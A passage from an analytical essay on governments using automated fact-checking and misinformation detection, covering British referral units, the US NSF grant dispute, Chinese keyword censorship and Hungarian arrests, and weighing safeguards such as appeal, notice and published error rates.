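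The government claimed that platforms had found that over 90% of its pandemic referrals broke their rules. But X told Big Brother Watch that 58% of the referrals it received between November 2020 and February 2023 broke no rule. If both figures cover the same period, X received at most about 17% of all referrals, even if the other platforms found a breach in every referral they received.

Neither figure measures whether the posts were true. Carlo infers that 58% of the posts reported to X did not contradict public health guidance, but that inference is too strong because X's moderators could also be wrong. The figure does suggest that X considered many of the referrals unjustified even after two rounds of human review.

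Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained in December 2022 of an "erosion of oversight" because the government would not let it examine the unit, according to Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall’s Ministry of Truth* (2023). The Covid-19 Inquiry, which published Hallett's *Module 4 Report* on vaccines in April 2026, defended the unit on the grounds that it had clear policies and flagged only public posts, according to GB News' *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'*. That defence addresses the complaint about privacy, but not the complaint that reports on misinformation included accurate posts and political opinions.

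The unit has been called the National Security Online Information Team since late 2023. The government has also developed its own data platform for this work. In its *Response* (2024) to a request for documents, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology released some contracts but withheld the platform's operating model, arguing that hostile states could exploit the details. That argument is reasonable for search terms, but it is a weak reason to withhold error rates.

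### The American dispute over research grants

In the United States, the argument was about tools that researchers were still developing. From 2021, the National Science Foundation put about $39 million into a research programme on trust and authenticity online. In February 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee and one of its subcommittees argued in *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation* that the agency was paying for AI tools that would let others censor speech on a large scale.

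The critics' best evidence concerned WiseDex, a University of Michigan project that used AI and crowds of human raters to help platforms flag posts. In its pitch, the team offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The NSF replied that it does not censor and has no role in content policies. Researchers in the field similarly said that they supply information and that journalists or platforms decide what to do with it.

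The committee's staff documented plans and sales language rather than posts that the tools had removed on government orders. They also grouped together very different projects. One of them, Search Lit, was meant to teach people to find and assess information online, which doesn't involve removing posts. The researchers' defence is incomplete too, because a tool that flags posts makes mass removal easier, no matter who makes the final decision.

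In January 2025, President Trump signed an order against federal involvement in censorship. That April, the NSF stopped supporting research on combating misinformation that "could be used to infringe" protected speech. It also cancelled hundreds of grants, many of them about diversity rather than misinformation. Almost any text classifier could be used to infringe protected speech, so the criterion does little to separate dangerous projects from harmless ones. It could also exclude studies that critics of censorship should want, such as those measuring how often classifiers wrongly flag lawful speech.

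### Arrests and keyword lists

Police and censors suppressed accurate information about COVID-19 without using language models. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about seven cases of SARS. Police reprimanded him for making untrue statements, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand only after his death. The disease was not the original SARS, so a fact-checker reading his message literally might also have marked it false, even though the warning was sound.

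In March 2020, Hungary introduced prison terms of up to five years for spreading falsehoods or distorted truths that could hinder its response to the pandemic. That May, police took in an opposition supporter for questioning over a Facebook post about emptied hospital beds, even though the government had ordered hospitals to free beds. By February 2021, Human Rights Watch had counted at least 83 governments that had used the pandemic to justify violating free speech or peaceful assembly, a count that covers more than "fake news" laws.

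Chinese platforms used simpler software. *Censored Contagion* (Ruan, Knockel and Crete-Nishihata, 2020), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found that YY, a live-streaming service, added 45 terms about the outbreak to its blocklist on 31 December 2019, including "Wuhan seafood market". The researchers also sent test messages through WeChat, a messaging app, and found 516 blocked keyword combinations between 1 January and 15 February 2020. WeChat blocked a message if it contained every keyword in a combination. The software did not check whether messages were true, and the combinations blocked criticism and neutral references to government policy as well as rumours.

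A language model would make such control cheaper and harder to study. Checking a claim cost less than $0.08 in the COVID-19 test by Li and colleagues, and at that rate a government could check a million posts for under $80,000. With the error rates and the 0.3% base rate from the Facebook example, if the police questioned 100 people over flagged posts, about 95 of them would have posted nothing false.

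Users can evade a keyword list by changing a word, and researchers can partly reconstruct the list by sending test messages. A language model can recognise a reworded claim, and it has no list of banned phrases for outsiders to recover. An author who receives only a score would also have trouble appealing, because the score does not show which statement or evidence is in dispute.

### Unclear purposes and unequal burdens

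Researchers often do not specify who will use their systems. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, analysed 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking. They recorded each paper's aims, the proposed means, and who would be involved. Many papers omitted some of this or proposed means that did not fit their aims, and few had evidence that their approach would work in practice. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that such vagueness encourages exaggerated claims and makes criticism harder.

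The WiseDex pitch named its customers and what they would do with the tool, which gave opponents something specific to dispute. A paper whose only stated aim is to "combat misinformation" could describe software for a newsroom or for a censor. The intended user affects which errors matter, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes of a journalist's time but can lead a censor to have the author questioned by police.

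Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022) examine who bears these harms in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*. They ask who is represented in the data, who takes part in decisions, whom the system treats as credible, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. Their framework covers the people a claim is about as well as those who post or read it. In the British case, Carlo wrote a post that was recorded, and an official made a false statement about Hartley-Brewer, a harm that a test of accuracy on posts would have missed.

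Neumann and colleagues also suggest ways to measure unfairness at different stages of the process. A system could judge every claim it receives equally well and still be unfair if its operators search mainly for one side's claims, so the keywords a government chooses need auditing as much as the classifier does.

### Testing the safeguards

The safeguards usually proposed for government use are having a person make the decision, notice to the author, a right of appeal, published error rates and limits on how the system is used. The value of these safeguards depends on whether a government is making mistakes or deliberately suppressing criticism.

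| Safeguard | British referrals | Hungarian arrests | Chinese keyword blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Already required; X still found no breach in 58% of cases | Police already made the decision | Little help if staff must follow the same orders |
| Notice | Would let authors contest a referral | Arrives with the police | Would reveal what is banned |
| Appeal | Possible only if authors know of the referral | Helps after the harm is done | Needs an independent body |
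| Published error rates | Would expose excessive referrals | Do not protect an individual suspect | Miss the point, since the lists do not judge truth |
| Limits on use | Could exclude opinions about policy | Could prevent the arrests | Could end the blocking |

Human review catches fewer of a model's errors than one might expect, because people often accept a wrong verdict when the explanation is persuasive. Officials could reduce this problem by recording their own judgment before seeing the model's verdict.

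People need to know that an official has reported their posts before they can appeal. Hartley-Brewer obtained a correction only because she had asked for her records. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to federal officials' contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown a sufficient link between those contacts and the restrictions on their posts. People who never learn that an official reported them will struggle to show such a link.

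The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some of these protections. Platforms must explain why they removed or restricted a post and whether they used automation. All but the smallest must also offer a complaint process that does not rely on automation alone, and publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy. These duties apply to platforms, so they would not cover a ministry that only records posts in an internal report. British government policy requires departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, with exemptions on grounds such as national security.

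Error rates would be fairly cheap to measure. Independent experts could judge a random sample of 400 flagged posts to estimate the share of correct flags to within about 5 percentage points. They would need a separate sample of unflagged posts to estimate how much misinformation the system misses. In its 2021 evidence, Logically called for independent audits of platforms' transparency reports, and governments could also require independent audits of contractors such as Logically.

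Limits on use matter most when the government itself is the danger, but such a government is also the least likely to accept them. Contracts can set some limits, but they can also encourage wider use. Fang reports in *British AI firm helped censor activists* that Logically's proposal to Oregon's Secretary of State offered "unlimited takedown attempts", though the office said it had no authority or desire to censor speech.

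Carlo wants Parliament to authorise this kind of work, an independent body to oversee it, and the government to stop referring lawful posts. The last proposal would prevent the worst abuses, but it would also stop officials from alerting a platform to a lawful post that recommends drinking bleach. A narrower rule could let officials refer lawful posts only if they make checkable claims that pose a serious physical danger, and forbid officials from recording opinions about policy as misinformation.

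The use of falseness scores needs stricter limits where criminal penalties are involved. Since January 2024, it has been an offence under British law to send a message knowing that it is false and intending it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. Even a very accurate falseness score could not establish the offence, because it does not measure what the sender knew or intended.
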